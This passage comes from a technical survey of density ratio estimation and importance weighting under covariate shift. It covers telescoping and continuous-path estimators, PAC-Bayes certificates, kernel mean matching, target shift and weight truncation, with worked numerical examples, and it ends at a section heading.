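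However, *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) points out that each intermediate ratio adds its own estimation error. If ten log ratios are each too high by 0.1, the weight is too large by a factor of 2.7. The classifiers also have to extrapolate. The last one learns from inputs near 4.5 and 5, but weighting a training example near 0 requires the classifier's output near 0. A linear model for the log ratio would extrapolate correctly in this example, while a flexible network might not.

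The number and choice of waymarks (intermediate distributions) also matter. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) uses the method to estimate likelihood ratios and calls the choice of waymarks crucial. According to *Dequantified Diffusion-Schrödinger Bridge for Density Ratio Estimation* (2025), adding waymarks improves accuracy but requires more computation, and neighbouring distributions may still be too far apart. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) replaces the separate two-way classifiers with multinomial logistic regression, which distinguishes several distributions at once.

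The lower bound for the unknown half applies to every algorithm, including telescoping. Telescoping also leaves the second moment of the weights unchanged, so 10,000 training examples would still be too few for the shift of five standard deviations, even if the network recovered every weight exactly.

### Continuous paths between distributions

Many newer methods use a continuous path of distributions p_t, from training at t = 0 to the target at t = 1. They estimate the time score, which is the rate at which log p_t(x) changes with t, and integrate it:

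log w(x) = ∫₀¹ (∂/∂t) log p_t(x) dt.

For the shift of five standard deviations, the distribution at time t has mean 5t. Its time score is 5(x − 5t), and integrating this from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the exact log ratio, 5x − 12.5. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) contrasts this approach with telescoping, which needs a separate network for each step.

In general, the time score has no known formula because p_t depends on the unknown target. *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (Yu, Klami and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by fixing the target input used in each mixture. If the starting distribution is normal, each mixture is then also normal and its time score has a formula. The unknown time score is an average of these known scores, so a network can learn it by ordinary regression.

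The main gain is speed. For two normal distributions four standard deviations apart in every coordinate, the new method took about 5 milliseconds per training step, compared with 15 for the earlier continuous method, and was more accurate after the same number of steps. On images of handwritten digits, it took 58 milliseconds instead of 347 and had a slightly better likelihood score (1.26 bits per dimension compared with 1.30). Yu and colleagues warn that this score can mislead when the estimated density does not integrate to one. They also estimated mutual information accurately in 320 dimensions, but for that test they built the covariance structure into the model.

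Yu and colleagues prove that the square of the KL divergence between the target and its estimate is at most the sum of two terms, one for replacing the integral with a finite number of steps and one for errors in the time score. In the example with five standard deviations, the first term alone allows a KL divergence of 1.8 with 10 steps and 0.18 with 100. The second term shrinks in proportion to 1/N, much faster than one would expect from Kitazawa's rate, because Yu and colleagues assume a parametric model that contains the true time score. They also assume that the time score changes smoothly with t, and leave the comparison of different paths to future work.

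*A Minimum Variance Path Principle* (2026) notes that the convenient assumption of a normal starting distribution may not hold in wider applications. In covariate shift, both distributions are usually unknown. The paper still assumes overlap, so a better path between the two distributions does not help in regions with no training inputs.

### Ratio error and sampling error

An error in the estimated weights carries over to the estimated target loss. Suppose an analyst has n training examples with losses ℓ_i and estimated weights ŵ(x_i). The true target loss minus the reweighted estimate is

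E_train[(w − ŵ) · L] + ( E_train[ŵ · L] − (1/n) Σ ŵ(x_i) · ℓ_i ).

The first term is the ratio error, which remains no matter how many labelled examples the analyst collects. The second is the sampling error, which would exist even if the estimated weights were exact.

*Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, by Enabe and Provasi, bounds the sampling error with a PAC-Bayes guarantee. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A PAC-Bayes guarantee covers a predictor drawn at random from a distribution over models. The analyst chooses one distribution over models before seeing the data, called the prior, and another afterwards, called the posterior. If the weighted loss always lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the sampling error averaged over the posterior is at most

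√( (KL(posterior‖prior) + log(1/δ) + log n + 2) / (2n − 1) ).

For 10,000 examples, a divergence of 10 between posterior and prior, and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.035. Weights of up to 5 require rescaling the loss, which raises the bound to 0.17. The "anytime" version holds for all sample sizes above a minimum at once, so the analyst can monitor the bound and decide when to stop. With a minimum of 100 examples and epochs that double in length, it gives 0.22 in the same example.

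The analyst can compute this bound from the data if the ratio network was trained on separate data, but the ratio error depends on the unknown true weights. For a loss between 0 and 1, the ratio error is at most the L1 error of the estimated ratio. This helps when the L2 error is very large but the L1 error is small, though an L1 error of 1 is enough to make the guarantee useless.

The training loss does not reveal the ratio error either. The least-squares loss satisfies

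E_train[ŵ²]/2 − E_target[ŵ] = E_train[(ŵ − w)²]/2 − S/2.

Held-out data can therefore show which of two estimated ratios is closer to the truth, but not how close either is, because S is unknown and samples cannot give an upper limit on it. For example, if every weight is estimated as 1, the L1 error is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when the target is the unknown half. Samples without matches look the same in both cases.

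Reducing one error can increase the other, as with the quantile weights that Cortes and colleagues tested. Capping the weights or replacing them with relative ratios, which cannot exceed a chosen limit, is a compromise between the two errors.

### Tests of the certificate

Enabe and Provasi first tested their method on normal distributions with known weights. For a shift of half a standard deviation, their basic network matched the target's mean and second moment to within sampling error, and the average weight was correct. But its L2 error was 0.127, above the 0.05 limit they had set in advance. Constraining the network to match these averages more closely reduced the error to 0.080. *Causal Density Functions* (2026) observes that small gaps in a finite set of averages validate only those averages, not the whole ratio.

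For larger shifts, the network underestimated the largest weights, which made the effective sample size look larger than it was. At a shift of two standard deviations, the effective sample size appeared to be 4.3% of the sample but was actually 1.8%. Diagnostics computed from estimated weights may therefore falsely reassure an analyst when the estimate is poor.

With the exact weights, the fixed-sample certificate covered the true loss in over 99% of trials. Enabe and Provasi then tested it with estimated weights on bank marketing data split by date and on five pairs of US states in census income data. Weighted training reduced the target error by 1.4% to 5.9% on four of the state pairs and increased it on the fifth. But the certificate's median coverage over the six splits was 70%, below the 90% they required.

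| Change in the share of positive labels | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Almost none (three splits) | 100% each |
| 6 percentage points | 40% |
| 14 percentage points | 30% |
| 42 percentage points | 0% |

Enabe and Provasi attribute the failures to label shift, which they take to violate the covariate shift assumption. That may be part of the explanation, but a change in label frequencies does not by itself violate the assumption. For example, if a disease is more common among old people, a target population with more old people has a higher proportion of cases, even though the risk at each age stays the same.

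The certificate could also have failed because of the ratio error. The reported bound covers only the sampling error, and capping the weights at 5 may have lowered the estimated loss further. The published results do not separate these causes. Including the ratio error in the certificate would require a justified upper limit on that error. One way to get such a limit is to assume a form for the ratio under which logistic regression has a proven guarantee.

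## Distributions from a known family

Logistic regression has such a guarantee when the training and target distributions belong to the same known family. Adil and Błasiok prove this as one case of a more general result. They estimate the target average of a function f, such as a bounded loss. They assume only that f lies between −1 and 1, and their other assumptions are all about the inputs. In the unknown-half example, the problem was intractable because the target could be any half of the inputs. If the target is known to be a normal distribution, it is completely described by its mean and covariance matrix, which are much easier to learn than an arbitrary half of the inputs.

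### Dividing one estimated density by another

The general algorithm needs a limit B, chosen so that the true ratio exceeds B/4 on at most a share ε of the target. It has three steps:

1. Estimate the training distribution to within ε/B in total variation distance, and the target distribution to within ε.
2. Divide the second estimate by the first to get an estimated weight ŵ(x).
3. Average ŵ(x) · f(x) over about B²/ε² labelled training examples, counting an example as zero if its estimated weight exceeds B.

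With probability at least 0.9, the result is within a constant multiple of ε of the true target average. Repeating the last step and taking the median makes failure less likely.

Researchers had generally advised against dividing one estimated density by another. Yu and Szepesvári (2012) argue in *Analysis of Kernel Mean Matching under Covariate Shift* that a small error in the training density can change the ratio a lot. This is true of individual weights, but the algorithm only needs an average.

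Suppose a group makes up 1% of the target and 0.1% of the training data, so its true weight is 10, and let the weight limit B be 40. If the analyst underestimates the training share as 0.05%, the weight doubles to 20, and the group counts as 0.1% × 20 = 2% of the target instead of 1%. Because the wrong weight applies to few training examples, the average moves by at most one percentage point. If the estimated share is 0.01%, the weight is 100 and the group would count as 10%. But this weight exceeds B, so the algorithm drops the group and loses only the 1% of the target that it represents.

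In general, an error in the estimated training density p̂_train changes the average by

Σ (p_train(x) − p̂_train(x)) · ŵ(x) · f(x),

where the sum covers the inputs that the algorithm keeps. No weight in this sum exceeds B. For a loss between 0 and 1, a total variation error of ε/B therefore changes the average by at most ε. This is why the training distribution has to be estimated B times more accurately than the target.

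The algorithm must also not discard too much of the target. If an input's estimated weight exceeds B, at least one of these must be true:

- Its true weight exceeds B/4. By assumption, such inputs make up at most ε of the target.
- The estimate of its target density is more than twice the true value. The estimate then exceeds the truth by more than the truth itself, so these inputs also make up at most ε of the target.
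- The estimate of its training density is less than half the true value. These inputs have a training probability of at most 2ε/B. Those with a true weight of at most B/4 therefore make up at most ε/2 of the target.

So the algorithm discards at most 2.5ε of the target. Adding ε for each of the two density estimates gives a total bias of at most 4.5ε for a loss between 0 and 1.

As in the earlier example of a rare region, it does not matter how large the true ratio is on the discarded part.

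### How many labelled examples are necessary

The last step needs only on the order of B/ε² labelled examples, rather than B²/ε², because the remaining weights average about 1 and never exceed B, so their second moment is at most about B. With B = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 1,000 examples instead of 10,000.

Adil and Błasiok also prove that if the true ratio exceeds B on a share 2ε of the target, any method needs at least order B/ε labelled examples, even if it knows both distributions. The inputs where the ratio exceeds B have training probability at most 2ε/B, so a smaller sample usually contains none of them, and f could be either 0 or 1 there.

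This lower bound is smaller than B/ε² by a factor of 1/ε, but some pairs of distributions require order B/ε² examples. Suppose the target is uniform over a known tenth of a very large set of training inputs. Estimating the average of an arbitrary function over that tenth takes about 1/ε² relevant examples. Only one training example in ten is relevant, so about 10/ε² training examples are needed. Neither lower bound includes the data needed to learn the distributions.

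### Normal distributions

For normal distributions, Adil and Błasiok estimate the means and covariances, divide one fitted density by the other, and discard nothing. In d dimensions this takes order d²/ε² samples, because a covariance matrix has about d²/2 distinct entries. If both distributions are known to have identity covariance, only the means must be estimated, and order d/ε² samples are enough. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, this reduces the number of samples from 1,000,000 to 10,000, ignoring constants.

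These results apply to nearby distributions, whose means and inverse covariances differ by at most a constant. The formulas don't show the effect of that constant, but for the earlier shift of five standard deviations, 10,000 samples would be of little use. The inverse covariances also have to be fairly close, because the second moment becomes infinite if the training distribution is much narrower than the target.

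The general algorithm also works for normal distributions. Adil and Błasiok estimate that it would take about d/ε⁴ samples in the isotropic case, with B close to 1/ε, but this seems too high. For a shift of one standard deviation, the ratio exceeds 36 on only 0.1% of the target, so B = 145 is enough for ε = 0.001. As ε shrinks, B grows more slowly than any power of 1/ε, so the number of samples eventually grows only slightly faster than 1/ε².

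The family does not have to be exactly right, because the proof needs only small total variation errors. But a worse fit can make the error estimate badly wrong. Suppose training inputs are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and target inputs are the same except that 5% lie in a separate cluster around 5. An analyst who assumes a pure shift in mean estimates the target mean as 0.25. If a model is wrong on every input above 3 and right on the rest, its true target error is 5.0%, but reweighting gives an estimate of 0.3%. A plot of the target inputs would reveal the cluster in this one-dimensional example, but might not if the inputs had a hundred dimensions.

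### Exponential families

Normal distributions are one example of an exponential family, a set of distributions with densities of the form

p(x | θ) = h(x) · exp(θ · T(x) − A(θ)).

The functions h and T are the same for the whole family, θ is a list of parameters, and A(θ) makes the probabilities sum to one. The Poisson, gamma and binomial distributions also have this form. In the ratio of two members, h cancels:

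log w(x) = (θ_target − θ_train) · T(x) − A(θ_target) + A(θ_train).

The log ratio is therefore linear in T(x), as logistic regression assumes. Suppose the number of times a patient visits a hospital has a Poisson distribution with mean 2 in training and 3 in the target. The log weight of a patient with k visits is then k · log(3/2) − 1, or about 0.41k − 1. A classifier that learns this slope and intercept gives the weight for every number of visits, including those that never occurred in the sample.

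Adil and Błasiok connect this classifier to their general algorithm by showing that any classifier's probabilities correspond to some pair of estimated distributions, even though the classifier never computes them. The KL divergences from the true distributions to these estimates add up to at most twice the classifier's excess loss, which is its expected loss minus the lowest achievable loss. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so a low excess loss guarantees that both estimates are accurate enough to use after truncation.

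Since the second moment S is also the target average of w(x), Markov's inequality implies that at most a share ε of the target has weights above S/ε. The analyst can therefore set B to about S/ε, though other moment conditions are possible. The required sample size then follows in three steps:

- The training distribution must be accurate to ε/B, which is about ε²/S.
- Pinsker's inequality squares this, so the excess loss must be about ε⁴/S².
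- The proof estimates the loss of every candidate classifier to that accuracy, which squares it again and takes order S⁴/ε⁸ samples.

The total number of samples needed is of order S⁴D/ε⁸, where D is the number of parameters. (Adil and Błasiok write B for the second moment, and the bound in their full theorem also depends on the size of the coefficients and of T(x).) With S = 10, D = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is 10^13 samples before constants. The bound is polynomial, but nobody could collect that many patient records, labelled or unlabelled.

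Logistic regression probably needs far fewer samples than the general theorem requires. For nearby isotropic normal distributions, the theorem requires on the order of d/ε⁸ samples, or a billion when d = 10 and ε = 0.1. Adil and Błasiok show separately that on the order of d/ε² samples are enough once the sample size exceeds about d log d, which reduces the billion to about 1,000. For other families, standard large-sample theory suggests that a correctly specified logistic regression has an excess loss of about D/(2n). Reducing the excess loss to ε⁴/S² would then take about five million samples in the earlier example, instead of 10^13. Adil and Błasiok give no lower bound close to S⁴D/ε⁸, so the large exponent may be an artifact of the proof.

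Estimating the weights can add very little error when the assumed family is correct. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies prediction intervals whose calibration examples are reweighted to match the target. In one example, inputs lie between 0 and 1 and each distribution has a single unknown parameter. The scaled variance of the interval's error rate is 0.736 with the exact weights. The predicted effect of estimating the weights ranges from a decrease of 0.019 to an increase of 0.075 (about 10%), depending on which samples the analyst uses.

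### Log ratios in a kernel space

The log ratio may not be linear in any short list of known features. Adil and Błasiok therefore extend their result to reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces. A kernel K(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are, for example by exp(−|x − x′|²/2). The corresponding space contains all weighted sums of the form

g(x) = Σ a_i · K(x_i, x),

together with the limits of such sums. Every function in the space has a norm ‖g‖, which measures its complexity relative to the kernel. For the sum above, ‖g‖² = Σ a_i · a_j · K(x_i, x_j), over all pairs i and j. The value of g at any input x is at most ‖g‖ · √K(x, x).

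If log w(x) belongs to such a space, kernel logistic regression can estimate it by fitting one coefficient per sampled input. The requirement is again of order S⁴D/ε⁸, where D now depends on the average size of K(x, x) times the squared norm of the log ratio. Only the ratio has to be well behaved, so the training and target distributions can both be highly irregular if their irregularities cancel.

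The choice of kernel determines which shifts are possible. For the kernel exp(−|x − x′|²/2), K(x, x) is always 1, so a log ratio with norm 5 cannot exceed 5, and no weight can exceed e⁵, or about 148. This rules out even a small shift in the mean of a normal distribution, because the density ratio then has no upper limit. The kernel 1 + x · x′ allows that shift because its space contains all linear functions.

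Assuming that log w(x) belongs to a kernel space is useful only with a reasonable limit on its norm. For example, if there are N possible inputs and K(x, x′) is 1 when the inputs are the same and 0 otherwise, every function on the inputs belongs to the space, so the assumption alone rules nothing out. If we modify the unknown-half example so that the weights are 1.9 on a random half of the inputs and 0.1 on the rest, the squared norm of the log ratio is about 2.9N, so the sample size in the guarantee grows in proportion to N.

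### Kernel mean matching

Kernel mean matching uses the same kind of space but restricts the function f whose average the analyst wants, rather than the ratio. It chooses a weight between 0 and B for each training example so that the weighted training averages of the kernel's features match their target averages. If f is a linear combination of those features, its weighted training average also matches its target average.

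The weights can be wrong. Suppose training inputs are 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and target inputs are always 1. The true weights are 0, 3 and 0. If the only features are a constant and x itself, giving every example a weight of 1 also matches the target averages of the features, because both distributions have mean 1. These weights give the correct average for any linear function of x, but for x² they give 5/3 instead of 1.

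Yu and Szepesvári analyse the method for labels between 0 and 1 and a ratio of at most B. Let f(x) be the expected label at x, or the expected loss if the analyst is evaluating a model. When f belongs to the kernel space, the error shrinks at the usual rate of one over the square root of the sample size. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

(1 + 2C‖f‖) · √( 2 · (B²/n_train + 1/n_target) · log(6/δ) ),

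where C² is the largest value of K(x, x). For B = 10, C = 1, ‖f‖ = 1 and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.93 with 10,000 inputs from each distribution and 0.09 with a million.

If f lies outside the space, the rate depends on how well functions in the space can approximate it. With a smoothness parameter θ, the error shrinks like n^(−θ/(2θ+4)). This is n^(−1/4) for θ = 2, so halving the error takes 16 times as many samples. The analyst does not need to know θ. In unfavourable cases, such as a Gaussian kernel and a function with only a few derivatives, the error bound shrinks like a power of 1/log n. If that power is 1, going from a thousand samples to a million roughly halves the bound.

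This matters for estimating a classifier's error rate, because the expected error usually jumps at the decision boundary, while functions in a Gaussian kernel space are smooth and cannot jump. Adil and Błasiok's algorithms allow any bounded f, including one that jumps, but need assumptions about the distributions instead.

A simpler approach is to learn f from the training data and average its predictions over the target inputs. Yu and Szepesvári conclude that kernel mean matching is better than this plug-in method, because their bound for the plug-in method shrinks only like n_train^(−1/4), even for very smooth functions. Their conclusion rests on comparing upper bounds, and a looser upper bound does not prove that a method is worse.

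Adil and Błasiok show that a different plug-in method matches the standard guarantee for kernel mean matching, in both training examples and target inputs. Suppose ‖f‖ is at most M. The method finds the function of norm at most M with the smallest average absolute error on the training examples, then averages its predictions over the target inputs. The first step needs order (MB/ε)² training examples to reach a training error of ε/B. Since no weight exceeds B, the target error is then at most ε. The second step needs another (M/ε)² target inputs. The guarantee therefore does not explain why kernel mean matching often does better in practice.

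Adil and Błasiok assume the analyst observes f(x) exactly, while Yu and Szepesvári allow noisy labels. When labels are noisy, minimising absolute error estimates the median label at each input instead of the mean, so the simple argument no longer applies.

The following table gives the guaranteed orders of magnitude, without constants, when d, D, S and B are all 10, M is 1 and ε is 0.1.

| What is assumed | Order of samples | Value |
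|---|---|---|
| Nearby isotropic normal distributions | d/ε² | 1,000 |
| Nearby normal distributions | d²/ε² | 10,000 |
| Exponential family, or log ratio in a kernel space | S⁴D/ε⁸ | 10^13 |
| Bounded ratio, and f in a kernel space | (MB/ε)² | 10,000 |

### Shifts in only a few variables

Kernel mean matching assigns weights only to the training examples. Que and Belkin, in *Inverse Density as an Inverse Problem*, use a related method to estimate the ratio as a function that can be evaluated at new inputs. If the ratio is smooth enough, their bound on the mean squared error shrinks roughly like n^(−1/(3.5 + d/2)) for n samples in d dimensions. Halving the bound takes about 32 times as many samples in three dimensions and about 10^16 times as many in 100 dimensions.

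If the inputs lie on a smooth three-dimensional surface inside a 100-dimensional space, d is 3, not 100. The method does not require the surface to be known. This may help with images or sensor readings in which a few underlying causes produce most of the variation.

The inputs can also fill the whole space while only a few variables shift. Split each input into variables u that shift and variables v whose distribution given u stays the same. Then

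w(u, v) = ( p_target(u) · p(v | u) ) / ( p_train(u) · p(v | u) ) = p_target(u)/p_train(u).

The distribution of v given u cancels in the density ratio, however complicated it is. Suppose an analyst has forty yes-or-no attributes and only ten known ones shift. Those ten have 1,024 possible combinations, while all forty have 1.1 trillion. With B = 10 and ε = 0.1, the general algorithm needs an estimate of the training distribution that is accurate to within 0.01. Learning it takes on the order of 10 million unlabeled training inputs for ten attributes and 10^16 for forty.

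If the analyst knows that ten attributes shift but not which ones, there are about 850 million possible sets. In principle, the analyst needs few additional samples to handle this uncertainty, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets. But searching through them all may take much longer.

Another option is to learn a low-dimensional representation of the inputs and estimate the ratio there. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) bounds the error of this approach, with separate terms for the ratio and the representation. Reducing the dimension makes the ratio easier to estimate, but it does not remove the error caused by leaving relevant information out of the representation.

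### Shifts in a continuous label

Target shift, an assumption used in place of covariate shift, holds that the distribution of inputs given the label stays the same, while the distribution of labels given the input can change. The weight then depends only on the label y, however many variables the input has.

Suppose 10% of patients in the training data have a disease, and fever occurs in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. At a new hospital, 50% of patients have fever. If target shift holds, 50% of patients there are sick, because 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%. The weights are then 5 for sick patients and 0.56 for healthy ones. The chance that someone with fever is sick rises from 31% to 80%, so covariate shift does not hold. If covariate shift held instead, only 17% of patients at the new hospital would be sick.

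With a continuous label, such as the severity of a disease, the analyst has to estimate a whole function w(y). *Learning under Target Shift*, published in September 2026, starts from the identity

p_target(x)/p_train(x) = E_train[ w(y) | x ].

The right-hand side is the average label weight among training examples with input x. The method uses labelled training examples and unlabelled target inputs to form a sample version of this equation, then uses kernels to find a function w(y) that satisfies it. Its error in the kernel norm shrinks at the rate n^(−ι/(2ι+2)), where ι measures the regularity of w. This is the best possible rate under that regularity assumption alone. For ι = 1, halving the error takes 16 times as many samples. The exponent does not depend on the number of input variables.

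The inputs must still be informative about the labels. If fever occurred in 52% of sick patients and 48% of healthy ones, an error of one percentage point in the target's fever rate would change the estimated share of sick patients by 25 points, compared with 1.7 points in the original example. The regularity condition excludes weight functions that depend too much on differences between labels that the inputs barely reflect. It is stricter than the usual smoothness conditions for kernel regression.

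The guarantee also applies only to large samples. With kernels bounded by 1, ι = 1 and 95% confidence, the theorem requires at least 940 million samples. For very regular weight functions, the minimum falls towards about 31,000.

Fitting a regression with these weights takes still more data. *Learning under Target Shift* shows that the regression reaches its best possible rate if n_ratio^(2ι/(2ι+2)) is at least n_regression, where n_ratio is the size of each sample used to estimate the weights and n_regression is the number of examples used to fit the regression. For ι = 1 and a regression fitted to 10,000 examples, meeting this condition would require 100 million labelled training examples, and as many unlabelled target inputs, to estimate the weights.

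## Ratios with no upper limit, handled by truncation

Most guarantees so far have assumed that the density ratio never exceeds a limit B, or that the analyst can drop the part of the target where it does. Liu and colleagues estimate the whole ratio even when it has no upper limit. In their example, training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the weight is −log(x), which exceeds 10 only for inputs below about 0.00005. These inputs make up 0.05% of the target, and capping their weights at 10 would change the target average of a loss between 0 and 1 by less than 0.0001.

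### How heavy the tail can be

The first condition is that E_train[w(x)^m] is finite for some m above 2. When w(x) = −log(x), this average is m factorial, so every moment is finite. Bounded ratios also meet the condition, as do ratios with exponentially thin tails, which Xu, Yu and Huang assume.

Heavier tails can violate it. If training inputs are uniform and the weight is 1/(2√x), even the second moment is infinite. Two normal distributions with the same mean have a finite m-th moment only if σ_train exceeds √((m − 1)/m) · σ_target. The factor rises from the 0.71 given earlier for m = 2 to 0.87 for m = 4, and it approaches 1 as m grows. (The theory covers only inputs in a bounded region, so normal distributions merely illustrate the condition.)

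### Three steps

Functions in a kernel space are bounded if the kernel is, so the kernel methods of the previous section cannot represent an unlimited ratio directly. Liu and colleagues begin instead with the relative ratio, which Yamada and colleagues introduced in 2013. It compares the target with a mixture in which a share α of the inputs comes from the target and the rest from training:

v(x) = p_target(x) / ( (1 − α) · p_train(x) + α · p_target(x) ) = w(x) / ( α · w(x) + 1 − α ).

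However large w(x) is, v(x) cannot exceed 1/α. The method then has three steps:

1. Estimate v(x) by a form of kernel mean matching, with the mixture in place of the training distribution.
2. Replace negative estimates with 0, and cap the others at B/(αB + 1 − α), which is the value of v(x) when the weight is B.
3. Convert the result back with ŵ = (1 − α) · v̂/(1 − α · v̂), which gives a weight between 0 and B.

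Earlier work used the relative ratio v(x) as a steadier substitute for the weight. Converting v(x) back to the weight removes the bias of this substitution but magnifies estimation errors. With α = 1/2, weights of 100 and 1,000 correspond to relative ratios of 1.980 and 1.998. If the true weight is 100 and the estimate of v(x) is too high by 0.018, or less than 1%, the converted weight is 1,000. An estimate of 2 would give an infinite weight, so the cap is applied before the conversion.

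### How smooth the relative ratio must be

The second condition is that v(x) belongs to the kernel space. A parameter ι, which must be at least 1/2, measures how smooth v(x) is relative to the kernel. If the kernel is continuous, the condition excludes ratios that jump. For example, when age is a continuous variable, the weight can't be 0.56 for everyone under 65 and 5 for everyone older.

The two conditions can conflict when the ratio has no upper limit. Suppose training inputs are uniform on an interval and the kernel is Gaussian or Laplace (exp(−|x − x′|)). A function in either kernel's space changes by at most a constant times √h between two inputs a distance h apart. If the ratio has no upper limit, v(x) must reach 1/α at some point. At distance h from that point, v(x) is within a constant times √h of 1/α, so the weight is at least a constant divided by √h. The squared weight therefore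 has an infinite average over the interval, which violates the moment condition.

Therefore, no unbounded ratio can satisfy both conditions in this setting, including the −log(x) example. Its relative ratio climbs too steeply near x = 0. With α = 1/2, the relative ratio is only 1.98 at x = 10^−43, yet it must reach 2 at x = 0.

Both conditions can hold if training inputs become rare near the point where the ratio grows. With a training density of 7x⁶ and a target density of 6x⁵, the weight is 6/(7x), which has no upper limit but has finite moments below the seventh. The relative ratio for α = 1/2 is 12/(6 + 7x), which is smooth enough for the Laplace kernel. The theory seems better suited to targets that shift somewhat toward regions where training data are sparse than to targets with a sharp spike.

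### How fast the estimate improves

With n unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the root mean square error of the estimated relative ratio shrinks like n^(−ι/(2ι+1)), the best possible rate under this smoothness condition. For ι = 1, the rate is n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as many inputs. For a kernel bounded by 1 and a confidence level of 95%, the theorem applies only with at least 82,000 inputs from each distribution when ι = 1, and at least 1.2 million when ι = 1/2.

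The error of the converted weights has two parts. Where the true weight is below B, conversion multiplies the error in v(x) by up to the order of B². Where it is above B, the cap itself causes an error, which the moment condition limits. Apart from constants, the sum is

B² · n^(−ι/(2ι+1)) + B^(−(m−2)/2).

A larger cap increases the first term and reduces the second. Liu and colleagues let B grow like n^(2ι/(m(2ι+1))), and their bound then scales as n^(−(ι/(2ι+1)) · (1 − 4/m)). They state the theorem for every m above 2, but this bound shrinks only if m is above 4.

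The paper's proof gives a faster rate with a smaller cap. If B grows like n^(2ι/((m+2)(2ι+1))), the two terms are equal and the exponent becomes −(ι/(2ι+1)) · (m − 2)/(m + 2), which is negative for every m above 2. For m = 6 and ι = 1, halving the bound takes 512 times as many inputs with the published cap and 64 times as many with the smaller one. If all moments are finite, either cap can come arbitrarily close to the rate for the relative ratio.

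### Unlabelled inputs needed for each labelled example

Liu and colleagues then use the estimated weights in a kernel regression fitted to labelled training examples. If all moments of the ratio are finite, the regression can come arbitrarily close to the best possible rate, provided that

n_unlabelled ≥ n_labelled^(1 + 1/(2ι)),

where n_unlabelled is the number of inputs from each distribution. With 10,000 labelled examples, this means a million unlabelled inputs from each for ι = 1 and 100 million for ι = 1/2. The requirement may be realistic for text from the web, which is plentiful without labels, but less so for patient records.

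With equal numbers of labelled and unlabelled inputs, the guarantee still gives a nearly optimal rate for some regression functions. For ι = 1, their smoothness, measured on a similar scale, must lie between 1 and 2.5.

These results describe how the error scales, but the sample sizes they require can be enormous. Suppose the regression function has smoothness 1, so the best possible rate is n_labelled^(−1/3). For an exponent within 0.1 of −1/3, the theorem as stated requires almost 10^21 labelled examples, even with a kernel bounded by 1. The theory also assumes that the regression function belongs to the kernel space.

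### What truncation costs

An analyst who knows the weights exactly may still want to cap them, because a few huge weights make the average noisy. Suppose the loss is never negative and never exceeds ℓ. Capping the weights at B lowers the expected estimate by

E_train[max(w(x) − B, 0) · L(x)] ≤ ℓ · E_train[max(w(x) − B, 0)] ≤ ℓ · P_target(w(x) > B).

Capping the ratio causes a bias of at most the target probability of the region where the ratio exceeds the cap, times the largest loss. Discarding the examples in that region instead has the same upper bound but usually causes more bias.

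The ratio 1/(2√x) shows the trade. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, calculate that the middle expression is ℓ/(4B) for this ratio. For a loss between 0 and 1 and 10,000 labelled examples, different caps have these effects:

| Cap B | Share of target above the cap | Largest bias | Second moment of capped weights | Limit on standard error |
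|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.05 | 1.40 | 0.012 |
| 25 | 2% | 0.01 | 2.21 | 0.015 |
| 250 | 0.2% | 0.001 | 3.36 | 0.018 |
| none | 0% | 0 | infinite | none |

A high cap works well here if the weights are known, because the second moment grows only with the logarithm of B. If the analyst has to estimate the weights by conversion, the first error term in Liu and colleagues' bound grows like B², which favours a lower cap.

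Truncation is unsafe when the largest losses fall on inputs whose ratios exceed the cap. Suppose 2% of the target data has ratios above a cap of 25, and a model is wrong on all of those inputs and right on the rest. Its true error is 2%, but the capped estimate averages 1%, and discarding the examples above the cap gives an estimate of 0%. If each error has a loss of 1,000, the true average loss is 20 and the capped estimate averages 10.

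This is a realistic danger because large weights occur where training examples are scarce, and a model is likely to do worse there. The bias always makes the model look better than it is. An analyst could defend a cap by showing that the worst plausible loss, multiplied by the share of target data with weights above the cap, is small enough to ignore.

### Protection against rare large errors

Limiting the weights helps mainly in the rare samples where the estimate goes badly wrong. *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting* (Metelli, Russo and Restelli) studies this in off-policy evaluation, which uses records of decisions made under one policy to estimate how another would perform. The paper assumes the weights are known and the function being averaged lies between −1 and 1.

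With 10,000 examples and a second moment of 10, Chebyshev's inequality limits the error for uncapped weights to 1.0 with 99.9% confidence. This limit cannot be much lower in general, because Metelli and colleagues construct a case in which the error is at least 0.57 with probability 0.1%. Using the relative ratio as the weight, without converting it back, lowers the limit to 0.27 in either direction. The best α is about 0.012, so no weight exceeds 85. The advantage grows with the required confidence, because the limit is proportional to √(1/δ) for uncapped weights and √(log(1/δ)) for the relative ratio, where δ is the probability of failure. Metelli and colleagues also prove that no estimator can improve on the second rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

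The relative ratio belongs to a family of corrections with two parameters, λ and s:

( (1 − λ) · w(x)^s + λ )^(1/s).

Setting s = −1 gives the relative ratio with α = λ. As s approaches 0, the formula becomes w(x)^(1−λ), which flattens the weights, and as s goes to minus infinity it becomes a cap at 1. The corrections treat large weights differently:

| True weight | Capped at 10 | Relative ratio, α = 0.1 | Square root |
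|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9.9 | 32 |

A cap changes only the weights above it, while the square root and the relative ratio change almost every weight. The square root still has no upper limit. The relative ratio is smooth, which helps when an algorithm uses gradients to improve a policy.

### Prediction sets with capped weights

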